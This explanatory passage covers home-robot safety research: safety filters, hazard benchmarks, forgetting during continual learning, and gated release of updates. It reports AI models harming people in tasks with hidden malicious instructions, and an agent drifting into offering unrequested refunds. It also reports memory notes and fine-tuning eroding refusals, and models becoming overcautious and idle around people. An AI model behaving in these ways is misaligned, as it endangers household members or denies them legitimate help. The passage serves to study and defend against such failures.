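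That perfect score shows that the filter enforces its rules, but not that the rules are complete, because the researchers counted only violations of those rules. They tested the rules separately on a set of just over 50. GPT-4o found 99% of the rules it should have, but only 60% of the rules it proposed were correct. Most of the errors were unnecessary restrictions, which make a robot less useful but seldom hurt anyone. A missing rule is more serious because the filter then does nothing about that hazard. The researchers had adjusted their prompt until it did well enough on their validation data, so results might be worse in a new kitchen.

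CORE's tests count a run as a failure if the rule itself was wrong. Ravichandran and colleagues ran 60 simulated trials in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential street. Half sent the robot towards a place it shouldn't go, such as past a line of traffic cones, and half gave it a safe route that the filter was supposed to leave alone. They then ran 30 laboratory trials with Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

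| Filter | Safe routes allowed, simulation | Unsafe routes prevented, simulation | Safe routes allowed, Spot | Unsafe routes prevented, Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance only | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Rules written in advance | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 | not tested | not tested |
| CORE | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| CORE given the correct rules | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | not tested | not tested |

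In one of CORE's four failures on Spot, the vision model generated a rule that was too strict and blocked a safe route. The other three came from misidentifying objects or misplacing the boundary. The filter always enforced the boundary it was given. The weak point was deciding what to avoid and where it was, which fits the argument of Tsai and colleagues, who cite the result.

Two failures in 15 unsafe trials are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The trials also covered only three tasks, each repeated five times, in a laboratory with desks and hazard signs. The results may not carry over to homes, where a hazard such as a child's skipping rope on the stairs isn't marked by a traffic cone or warning sign.

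### How well models recognise danger

The best-known tests of this knowledge include Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version, along with "constitutions", which are sets of written rules for robots to follow. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) followed with ASIMOV-2.0, which draws on injury reports from American hospitals. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from the grandmother's pill case in their mouth. The model must choose the most likely injury, judge how severe it would be, and assess whether telling the grandmother would help.

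The ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark has 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images paired with limits on what the robot can do. In September 2025, the three strongest models tested picked the right kind of injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average, but the top score for judging the effect of an action was 74%. Models did worse on video, where GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40% lower than on text. When models were asked to point at objects while respecting a limit such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", they broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Smaller, faster models generally did worse, which matters because a robot may have to run its model on board.

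Those models are now more than a year old. The current version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026 with Google's Gemini Robotics 2 models. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, it tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the new planning model beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It also stopped a humanoid when a person came close and resumed work once the area was clear. But when tested on finding the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average, which could be long enough to make a nearly full cup overflow.

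Several benchmarks test whole plans. An early one is SafeAgentBench (2024), cited in *EmbodiSafety* (2026). More recently, *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on hazardous household tasks. The best recognised more than 90% of unsafe single actions, but making a long plan that was both safe and successful was harder. Gemini 3 Pro did this 78.19% of the time, and every other model scored below 65%.

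A robot must also move safely when it carries out a safe plan. Zhu and colleagues let six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, control a robot arm in 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks. Harm rates ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. The researchers chose tasks that contained hazards or hidden malicious instructions, and they counted near misses such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, so these rates don't estimate harm on an ordinary day at home. But they show that even very capable models can't yet be left to handle such hazards alone.

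### What a filter can guarantee

The barrier condition is a mathematical proof, but it covers only the region that $h$ describes, so a filter cannot guarantee safety against hazards that $h$ leaves out. For example, if no rule identifies the coffee as hot, the filter may let the robot bring it close to a child. A hot glass can look almost identical to a cold one, so a robot with only ordinary cameras may be unable to tell them apart. Tsai and colleagues suggest adding other sensors, such as thermal ones.

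Rules can also arrive too late. CORE's vision model took 4.1 seconds to analyse an image, long enough for NEO to walk 5.7 metres. In both simulated trials where CORE let the robot go somewhere unsafe, the model produced the right rule only after the robot needed it. The proof assumes that the robot identifies an unsafe area before entering it.

Children cause another difficulty because they move. Brunke and colleagues tested static scenes, and Ravichandran and colleagues leave changing surroundings to future work. If a child runs at a robot at 1.5 m/s, $h$ falls at 1.5 m/s even when the robot stands still. With $\alpha = 0.25$, standing still no longer satisfies the condition once the child is within 6 metres of the boundary. The robot would have to back away, possibly into someone else. CORE's calculation also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, which a walking humanoid can't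 do.

Sometimes no movement obeys every rule. Brunke and colleagues avoided this problem by making an upright cup a preference instead of a strict limit. This preference cut the typical speed of rotation by 75% but didn't forbid tilting the cup. A robot with several strict limits would need to rank them, with avoiding a person above protecting the carpet.

When Ravichandran and colleagues include perception errors, they give a much weaker guarantee that at least 90% of journeys will be safe, provided their estimate of how often the model detects hazards is right. A home robot making 50 journeys a day could meet that standard and still make five unsafe ones each day. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* also cautioned that an earlier version of the company's feature for stopping near people was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

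### Several imperfect checks

An imperfect filter can still be worth having. The robot Spot went somewhere unsafe in all 15 trials with collision avoidance alone, but in only two with CORE. Few other safety measures in this field have made such a large difference on a real robot.

Zhu and colleagues tested a version with several layers, also called LEASH. It checks the request before the robot plans anything, checks each proposed action, and checks again just before steps that are hard to undo, such as opening the gripper or pouring. At each stage, a fast model computes a safety score from the camera images, and the robot proceeds only if the score is above a threshold. The model has to be fast because a general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check, and a task needed ten or more checks, which adds over three minutes. With LEASH, harm fell for all six models tested, and four of them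 caused none in 13 tasks on the physical robot. If each task was run once, the $3/n$ rule would exclude only harm rates above about 23%.

Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of hazards. If their errors are unrelated, 4% of hazards get past both, but if they miss the same hazards, 20% do. LEASH's checks use the same written safety policy and the same cameras, so they probably share some errors. The check on each action also receives only the last five actions, so it might miss that a pan was on the stove earlier, although the planning model has a longer record. A temperature sensor in the robot's hand would add a more independent layer, and the limits on force and speed would still apply if every check on meaning failed.

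More checks can also make a robot too cautious. A robot that refuses every task has a harm rate of zero, so Zhu and colleagues also measured how often the robot finished safe tasks. They found that LEASH largely preserved this rate, but that some models became overly cautious on the physical robot when people were present, even though they had continued smoothly in similar simulated scenes. Family homes often have someone in the room, so such a robot might be idle for much of the day.

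## How further learning can change a robot's behaviour

When a robot learns from new data after it is sold, its behaviour can drift, changing in ways nobody chose or approved. New training can overwrite old skills or weaken the robot's caution. The robot can also learn the wrong lesson from how a family reacts to it, or build up false or one-sided memories.

### How a robot forgets

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a model keeps all its skills in the same weights. Suppose a robot that can already put cups away now trains on folding towels. At each step, the training software works out which small change to the weights $\theta$ would reduce the error on towels, $L_{\text{new}}$, and makes that change:

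$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The same step changes the error on cups, $L_{\text{old}}$, by roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

If the towel and cup tasks need similar changes to the robot's weights, training on towels also makes it better with cups. If they need opposite changes, the robot gets worse with cups, and nothing in the towel data corrects this. After thousands of training steps, it may not be able to put a cup away at all.

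*Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026) describes a real robot that had learned to make a sandwich in four steps but lost this ability as it learned other tasks. After learning one more task, the robot skipped the steak and handled only the bread. Three tasks later it dropped the bread beside the plate, and four tasks later it completed none of the steps.

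The usual measure of forgetting is negative backward transfer (NBT). Suppose a robot learns $K$ tasks in order, and let $s_i(j)$ be its success rate on task $i$ after it has trained on task $j$. The average loss on task $i$ is

$$D_i = s_i(i) - \frac{s_i(i+1) + \dots + s_i(K)}{K-i}$$

and NBT averages these losses over all the tasks:

$$\text{NBT} = \frac{D_1 + \dots + D_{K-1}}{K}$$

The last task counts as a loss of zero, because no training follows it. Suppose a robot succeeds at cups 90% of the time at first, 60% after learning a second chore and 30% after a third. Its average loss on cups is 0.45. If its success on the second chore falls from 80% to 60%, its loss on that chore is 0.20, and NBT, the average across all three chores, is about 0.22. A negative score means that later training improved the earlier skills.

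### Replaying old examples

In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured NBT on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They compared three ways of training two VLAs, Pi0 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.5 from Nvidia, on ten tasks in a row.

Plain sequential training uses only the data for the current task. Elastic weight consolidation also uses only current data, but adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks:

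$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\right)^2$$

$F_i$ is an estimate of how strongly the old behaviour depends on weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value, like a spring that is stiffer for more important weights. Experience replay instead stores some examples of earlier tasks and mixes them into the new training, so that training also continues to correct errors on those tasks.

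| NBT (higher means more forgetting) | Pi0, LIBERO-Object | Pi0, LIBERO-10 | GR00T, LIBERO-Object | GR00T, LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.752 | 0.758 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.608 | 0.543 | 0.766 | 0.728 |
| Experience replay | −0.007 | −0.070 | 0.004 | 0.082 |

Elastic weight consolidation barely reduced forgetting, while replay nearly eliminated it in two pretrained vision-language-action models (VLAs), Pi0 and GR00T. With 1,000 stored samples per task, about 20% of the data, their average negative backward transfer (NBT, where higher means more forgetting) over four sets of LIBERO tasks was −0.016 for Pi0 and 0.027 for GR00T. Three small policies without pretraining scored 0.127 to 0.245. With 2% of the data, the VLAs scored about 0.1 to 0.2 and the small policies 0.4 to 0.5. With 0.2%, or ten samples per task, every policy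 forgot almost everything.

A low negative backward transfer (NBT) score, which indicates little forgetting, is reassuring only if success rates are also high, because a robot can't forget tasks it never learned. On one set of tasks, a version of Pi0 without pretraining had an NBT of −0.08 but succeeded only 53% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also found that "forgotten" skills are often still partly there. When they retrained Pi0 on a task it could no longer do, it regained its best performance in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, compared with 33% to 187% for a small policy. So a maker could repair a damaged VLA with fairly little retraining, provided that somebody notices the damage and the maker still has the old data. It may not have that data if it deletes household recordings to protect privacy.

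### Forgetting on real robots

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, ran a similar experiment on physical robot arms with Pi0.5, a successor to Pi0. They collected 4,000 demonstrations of ten tasks. Five tasks, such as hanging a cup on a rack, needed one arm, and five, such as folding a T-shirt, needed two. They scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with partial credit for completing some of the steps.

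| Training method | One arm: final average score | One arm: change on earlier tasks | Two arms: final average score | Two arms: change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 31.4 | −81.0 | 38.3 | −68.6 |
| Experience replay | 97.2 | +1.5 | 97.2 | +1.9 |
| All five tasks at once | 82.6 | does not apply | 83.2 | does not apply |

After training on the tasks one at a time without replay, the robot scored zero at hanging the cup. Adding replay prevented this and gave better results than training on all the tasks together for the same number of steps.

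Zhu, Hong and colleagues conclude that real robots forget more than simulations had suggested. They argue that simulated tasks resemble each other too closely, and that VLAs may have seen some of them in pretraining. But for plain sequential training, the numbers don't clearly show that real robots forget more. NBT counts the last task as zero, so we need to average LIBERO's losses over only the nine earlier tasks. This gives drops of 62 to 84 percentage points, and the drops of 69 and 81 on the real arms fall inside that range. The comparison is rough because the two scales differ.

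The results for very small amounts of replay do disagree, but in the opposite direction. When the real-robot team stored only 0.2% of the demonstrations, performance on earlier tasks fell by just 9 points, probably because their software always kept at least one whole demonstration per task, whereas the simulated version kept ten separate moments. For a maker with little storage, a few complete demonstrations may therefore be more useful than separate moments.

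How often the robot practises old tasks also matters. When 5% of training batches came from old tasks, the arms lost 21 points on them. At 20% they lost nothing. At 50% they retained the old tasks but had trouble learning new ones. Even 20% wasn't enough when one-arm and two-arm tasks alternated, because training on one arm suppressed the movements of the other. The researchers had to raise the share to 30% and replay two-arm tasks twice as often. So a setting that works for one series of chores may fail for the next.

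The team also found that the way software scales movements can cause problems. Training usually converts each movement to a standard range of numbers, based on the movements in the data. If an update changes the scale, the same model output produces a different movement. Keeping the first task's scale throughout worked best. On a home robot, a mismatch could presumably make an arm move further or faster than intended, although the experiment measured only task scores.

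### Remembering only in familiar conditions

Replay may preserve a skill only in the conditions where the robot practised it. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) repeated the LIBERO experiment with Pi0 and replay, and again found almost no forgetting. They then tested the same tasks with one of seven changes, such as different lighting, another camera angle, objects in other places or a reworded instruction.

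| NBT for Pi0 with replay | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 0.026 | −0.005 | −0.017 | −0.036 |
| Changed conditions (average) | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Just after learning a task, Pi0 already did worse at it when conditions changed. After Pi0 learned one or two more tasks, its success on the earlier task under changed conditions often fell to about zero, while its score in the original scene stayed high. Changing the lighting lowered success the least, and changing the arm's starting position lowered it the most.

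The model still seemed to register the changed scenes. Ruiz and colleagues trained a simple formula to read an object's position from the model's internal signals. A formula trained on the original scenes failed on the changed ones, but one trained on the changed scenes worked much better. The information was present, but in a form the rest of the model may no longer have been able to use. Ruiz and colleagues suspect that replay contributed to this, since every stored example came from the original conditions.

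This matters a lot in homes, where the light changes every evening and people move the chairs. After an update, a robot could pass every old test in the maker's laboratory and still have lost the skill in a family's kitchen. Storing examples from many different homes might help, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Losing caution through harmless training

A robot can also become less cautious while getting better at its chores. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse dangerous requests, then trains it on a thousand demonstrations of ordinary housework. Every demonstration shows a robot doing what somebody asked, so the training error doesn't rise if the model stops refusing, and each training step makes the model a little more likely to carry out an instruction.

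The evidence closest to a home robot comes from *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which uses pairs of tasks that need almost the same movements but differ in meaning, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. The researchers trained four VLAs on only the safe version of each task. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the dangerous ones.

The same thing happened on a real robot arm running Pi0. Over 100 trials of each instruction, it completed 46.0% of safe tasks and 39.6% of dangerous ones. When the task was to hand something to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, the arm completed the dangerous version 82% of the time.

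Adding demonstrations of refusal, in which the robot approaches and then returns to a resting position, cut dangerous completions from 39.6% to 0.4%. Safe completions hardly changed, at 47.4%. But in simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs that looked alike, including the baby task. The model may have learned to recognise scenes to avoid by their appearance, without learning why they are dangerous.

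The rise in dangerous completions in *HazardArena* mostly reflects greater skill, since early in training the models could hardly do either version of a task. The paper doesn't quite show that Pi0 lost any caution, because a robot can look safe when it is merely incapable. For a family, the result may be the same as if the robot had become less cautious, because an update that teaches it to handle bottles also teaches it to handle bottles of bleach.

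Language models offer clearer evidence that harmless training can remove caution. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained Llama 2, a small language model from 2023, to refuse harmful requests. They then trained it on ordinary data and measured how many harmful requests it complied with.

| Harmful requests answered after training on | Maths problems | Film reviews | Programming |
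|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| Replay of refusals | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The replay method, called dark experience replay, stores examples of refusals with the original model's output scores and penalises the new model when its scores differ. It used 250 stored examples for the maths and film-review training. As with robot skills, replaying examples of the old behaviour worked much better than restricting changes to the weights.

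However, replay lowered maths accuracy from 24.8% to 22%. In a harder test, where a tenth of the new data was harmful, the model with replay refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after plain training. A home robot with the same problem might refuse to pass an adult a bread knife.

The loss of caution can also speed up. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and tracked where its weights went. They first found a "danger direction" $V$, the change in weights that results from training on harmful answers. At each step $t$, they measured how far the model had moved that way:

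$$p(t) = (\theta_t - \theta_0)\cdot \frac{V}{\lVert V \rVert}$$

At first the weights moved quickly in the danger direction, but the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the weights moved more slowly, yet the score dropped below 1. If updates to a robot add up in the same way, several could each look harmless before the next one makes the robot much less safe. Comparing each version only with the previous one could miss this. But the experiment covered a single round of training on text, so applying it to a series of robot updates is a guess.

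### When some of the new data is harmful

Recordings from thousands of homes will almost certainly include some bad behaviour. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) tested how far the effects of training on such data can spread. They trained Gemma3-4B, a small model that takes images and text, on pictures of faces paired with racist answers. Another AI model then rated how harmful Gemma's answers to unrelated questions were, from 0 to 100. The researchers counted only the worst of three answers to each question.

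The score for questions with images rose from 1.37 before training to 70.71 afterwards, while the score for text-only questions reached only 41.19. A lighter form of training produced a wider gap, with scores of 39.12 for images and 1.19 for text. A maker who tested that second model only with typed questions would have found almost nothing wrong, but a robot gets most of its information through cameras.

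Mixing the harmful examples with nine times as many harmless ones still gave a score of 39.12. The reported score and margin of error are the same as for the lighter training, so one of the two figures may be a copying mistake. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples reduced the full effect from 70.71 to 40.79, still far from the original model's score.

These results come from one small model given a single round of training on deliberately harmful data, and ordinary housework data might not have the same effect. They still suggest that a maker should check household recordings before training on them, and test the new model with images.

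### Learning the wrong lesson from a family

A robot that learns from praise and correction needs to work out what people mean by them. Suppose it saves a clip of each action that someone praises and later trains on those clips. A six-year-old praises eight out of ten fast, rough swings in a game, but only two out of ten gentle ones. If the robot tries both equally often, its training data will contain four times as many rough swings as gentle ones. The robot then becomes rougher, the child laughs more, and the next round of data is even more one-sided. The robot may later play the same way with a toddler.

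The child's feedback accurately shows that the child enjoys the game, but it contains no information about how close the robot came to hurting someone.

A parent can cause a similar problem by overriding a warning. Say a robot warns that a pan is hot, and the parent tells it to carry on because they are wearing oven gloves. The robot might estimate the chance that a warning is useful as

$$\frac{a+1}{n+2}$$

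where $n$ is the number of warnings and $a$ is how many of them people acted on. After nine warnings that the parent overrode, the estimate is 1/11, or about 9%. If the robot is set to give only warnings with at least a 10% chance of being useful, it will now stay silent when a babysitter without gloves reaches for the pan. The parent meant "I already know", and the robot learned "this doesn't matter".

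Both examples are illustrations, and no published study appears to have tested them on a home robot. The nearest evidence comes from software agents. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a customer-service agent that learned from records of past successes and failures and began offering refunds to customers who hadn't asked for one. Refunds presumably please customers, much as rough play pleases a child, but they aren't what the company wanted. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that biased user feedback could also make language models with memory less safe.

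One remedy is to subtract a penalty for danger from the reward:

$$r' = r - \beta C$$

Here $r$ is the reward from the family, $C$ is a measure of danger and $\beta$ sets how much danger counts. The robot would have to measure $C$ itself, for instance from its speed and its distance from the child, so that laughter could not change it. To handle the overridden warning, the robot should instead record who overrode it and in what circumstances, and not apply one adult's choice to everyone in the home.

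### Memories that are false or one-sided

Stored memory can make a robot's behaviour drift even if its weights never change. If $x$ is a request and $M(x)$ stands for the notes that the robot looks up for it, the model's output is

$$y = \pi_\theta([x; M(x)])$$

Some notes are false from the start, perhaps because the robot misheard a name or believed a child who claimed to be allowed on the balcony. Others become false later, such as "The baby can't open the stair gate", which may be true in March but false by June.

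A robot's memory can also mislead it even when every note is true. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let seven language models build up notes from harmless household tasks in a simulation. All seven then complied with dangerous instructions more often than before, by 3 to 12 percentage points. GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 21.2% to 29.0%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 30.1% to 39.0%.

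The notes described how to get things done but contained little about when to stop, which made the models more inclined to act. In a second version of the experiment, the notes kept accumulating, and compliance rose early and never returned to its starting level. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, compliance stayed close to its starting level, so the notes' content caused the rise, not the longer input.

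Part of the increase came from greater competence, as in *HazardArena*. Zhao and colleagues examined household cases that had turned from safe to unsafe. In 18% to 39% of them, the notes had mainly helped the model format its answer correctly, where previously a badly formatted plan had kept it from completing the dangerous task. The models date from 2025 or earlier and planned tasks in simulation without controlling a robot, so current products may behave differently.

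In some cases the effect is much larger. *Your Agent May Misevolve* reports that the share of harmful requests that succeeded with a programming agent rose from 0.6% to 20.6% once the agent used lessons from its earlier work. In a related problem, the limits on AI toys can weaken over a single long conversation.

A parent who reads the robot's notes may catch a false one, but it is harder to spot that the notes are one-sided overall, because each note is accurate. In Zhao's experiments, saving notes about refusals as well made the models safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests.

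### Safe behaviour over many updates

The studies of robot learning mostly measure whether a robot can still do its tasks, and most studies of models losing caution test models that don't control a robot. *HazardArena* covers both robot learning and loss of caution, but it follows each model through only one round of training. No published study appears to have measured whether a home robot running a VLA stays safe around people through a series of updates.

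The closest example is a simulation by Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. A robot arm learned by trial and error to turn off a tap, press a button and close a drawer, then went through all three tasks again. A mug of coffee stood in the way, and the arm received a larger penalty the further it tipped the mug.

| Learning method | Task success | Total penalty for tipping |
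|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trial and error | 89% | 112,210 |
| With elastic weight consolidation | 88% | 130,253 |
| With a limit on the penalty | 85% | 68,818 |
| With elastic weight consolidation and the penalty subtracted from the reward | 14% | 25,014 |

Elastic weight consolidation alone did nothing to protect the mug. The method with a limit on the penalty did better overall, but the arm started tipping the mug again when it moved from the tap to the button, even though the rule about the mug hadn't changed. It did so again when it came to the button a second time, so it hadn't retained what it had learned there the first time. Subtracting the penalty from the reward avoided these relapses, but the arm then failed at most of its tasks.

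The penalties varied greatly between runs, and the arm used small policies without pretraining, which forget more than VLAs do. Still, the experiment shows that a robot can keep a skill but lose the caution it learned with it, even when the rule stays the same.

A few experiments have used physical robots. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) describes a method by Josifovski and colleagues that protects important weights while a robot adapts from simulation to the real world. In the conditions they tested, it reduced forgetting and kept unsafe behaviour under control on average, but a limit on the average still allows individual accidents. *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (2026) counted collisions and losses of balance over 20 episodes while a ground robot learned to get around. Neither result is much evidence of how a humanoid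 would behave while learning to cook in a home with a toddler.

A separate safety filter would still help, because it doesn't depend on the policy's memory. But *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that an update can also disrupt the filter or its monitor. For example, a monitor that learned to predict falls from the robot's old way of walking may predict them less accurately from the new one. The survey recommends testing the updated policy together with its monitor, filter and fallback.

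Researchers could fill much of this gap with existing methods. A laboratory could teach a robot ten harmless chores, one at a time, and after each one repeat the same safety trials, such as stopping for a child-sized dummy and refusing to hand it scissors. The drop in the pass rate would measure lost caution just as NBT measures lost skill. The trials should include different rooms and lighting, given what happened to Pi0. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that every version fails less than about 1% of the time would take 300 trials per safety check after each update, or 3,000 over all ten.

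## Approving and reversing updates to a robot in use

A maker can let a home robot learn and still keep its safety requirements fixed, but only if the maker controls which changes reach the robot and can undo the bad ones.

### Deciding what the robot may learn

The maker first needs to list what learning may and may not change. The robot might be allowed to learn where a family keeps its cups or how to fold an unfamiliar towel, but not to raise its force limit or adopt a new rule about who may have scissors.

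The list should also name who may change each rule. Tsai and colleagues propose that a robot receive its task and its safety rules through separate inputs, with a record of who set each rule. An owner could then relax one rule without relaxing the others. A warning label could alert the robot to a hazard but couldn't cancel a rule. It's an open question whether a model would keep the two inputs apart after further training.

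Further training can overwrite the caution a robot has learned, so that caution is harder to protect than a speed limit, which the software can store as a separate number. Anything the robot must never unlearn therefore has to be stored outside the weights that training adjusts.

### Freezing the safety layer

A frozen safety layer holds the speed and force limits, the safety filter and the stopping routine. It runs separately from the policy, and no training process can write to it.

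Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, built a related system for simulated robot arms. A fixed decision layer chose between skills that kept retraining, and another layer screened each movement. To confirm that the decision layer stayed fixed, they gave it the same 100 inputs across 20 rounds of training and checked that its outputs stayed identical byte for byte. A maker could check a safety layer the same way after every update. Freezing a layer also makes faults easier to trace, since only the retrained parts can have changed.

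The layer that screened movements cut rule violations by 98% to 100% on five of the six tasks, but the robot completed none of them. The researchers had placed a forbidden zone across the middle of the workspace, so the layer cancelled most of the arm's movements. A programming mistake also gave the layer the wrong position for the arm. The original test couldn't reveal either problem because it counted violations but not completed tasks. A safety layer should therefore be required to let the robot finish ordinary chores as well as stop it when there is danger.

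A maker will sometimes need to correct the frozen layer, for instance if it fails to detect glass tables. The maker should treat the corrected layer as new and repeat all of its safety tests.

### The release gate

A release gate is a fixed set of tests that a new version must pass before it runs in homes. For a family robot, some of these tests should simulate encounters with children. A child-sized dummy could step out from behind a sofa, a toddler mannequin could reach for a mug the robot is carrying, and a recorded child's voice could ask for scissors. Each case needs a harmless counterpart, such as an adult asking for the same scissors, so that a robot can't pass by refusing everything. Testers should also vary the rooms and lighting.

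Experiments suggest that updates are worth checking before a robot adopts them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, let a robot arm retrain its vision-language-action model on its own attempts at a task. The system adopted a new version only if overall success held up, the skills it was meant to improve had improved, and skills from earlier updates hadn't got worse. It discarded versions with too few trials to judge. In all, it rejected 5 of 12 new versions.

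Across ten simulated tasks, the arm succeeded 73.8% of the time when the gate decided which retrained versions to adopt, 65.8% when it retrained on a fixed schedule and adopted every version, and 64.8% when it never retrained. The gated system also chose when to retrain, so the gate may not account for all of the improvement. On a real arm, a version the researchers forced into use succeeded in 4 of 20 trials, compared with 8 of 20 for the old version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

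A system can end up worse at some tasks even when updates must be approved before use. On three simulated tasks that the original policy could do alone, the system that retrained succeeded 80.0% of the time, compared with 89.3% for the system that did not retrain.

Qin and colleagues used a simpler gate. They gave the old and new versions 30 attempts each and rejected the new one if its average score was more than 10% lower. The gate stopped all 12 versions they had deliberately damaged, although the damage was large enough to make this almost certain. It also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged versions, some of which may have been worse than the old version.

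A gate like this can also let a robot decline slowly. If each of twelve monthly updates lowered the robot's score by 9%, all of them would pass, and the score would end the year at 32% of its original value. The maker should therefore compare each new version with a fixed reference version as well as with the previous one.

### How many trials an update needs

Both gates measured how well the robot did its tasks. Serious harm should be much rarer than a task failure such as a dropped towel, so ruling it out takes far more trials.

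The $3/n$ rule comes from a short calculation. Suppose the true chance of harm in one trial is $p$. The chance of seeing no harm in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The table applies this to a maker that updates its robots monthly. The testing times assume an automated rig, cited in a 1X technical report, that can run about 850 trials a day.

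| Harm rate to rule out | Clean trials per version | Time on one rig | Trials per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | under half a day | 3,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3.5 days | 36,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 35 days | 360,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 353 days | 3.6 million |

At 1 in 10,000, one rig would still be testing the January version when the February version was ready. Six rigs could finish in six days, but this kind of rig handles only tabletop tasks. Trials in which a humanoid walks past a child dummy would take longer.

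The robot also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate of harmful events is exactly 1 in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without one. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. If one harmful event occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the maker needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

Even a limit of one harmful event per 10,000 tasks isn't strict, because it would allow 20 harmful events a day if 10,000 robots each did 20 tasks a day.

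The maker has to repeat these trials for every retrained version, but a frozen safety layer can reduce the work. Suppose the new policy proposes a dangerous action in at most 1% of tasks, and the layer misses at most 1% of dangerous actions. Harm then happens in at most 1 task in 10,000. Testers can support the first figure by running 300 tasks in which the policy proposes no dangerous action, and the second by giving the layer 300 dangerous actions and seeing it stop them all. This takes 600 trials instead of 30,000, but the confidence that both limits hold is closer to 90% than 95%.

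This shortcut works only if the new policy makes the kinds of mistakes that the layer is good at catching. If retraining produces a new kind of mistake and the layer misses 20% of those, the limit rises to 1 in 500. Testers should therefore include in their tests dangerous actions that the new policy proposes, and not rely on last year's examples.

### What simulation can replace

1X (2025) says that physically testing each policy in every situation that could arise in a home would take several lifetimes. One round of training can produce dozens of candidates, and fully evaluating one takes days to weeks. The company therefore built a "world model" that takes camera images and a planned series of movements, generates a video of the result, and predicts whether the robot will succeed.

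Such a model is useful for choosing between candidate policies. 1X calculates that if two policies' true success rates differ by 15 percentage points, a simulator that predicts success or failure correctly 70% of the time will pick the better one 90% of the time.

The same accuracy is of little use for measuring rare harm. In 10,000 runs with one truly harmful event, a simulator that is wrong 30% of the time would raise about 3,000 false alarms and might still miss the real event. It may also predict success too often. 1X found that its model did this when trained without examples of failure, sometimes moving objects to where the robot could handle them more easily. The model also performed poorly with objects that weren't in its training data, and every home has such objects. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also warns that errors in world models can make simulated tests unreliable.

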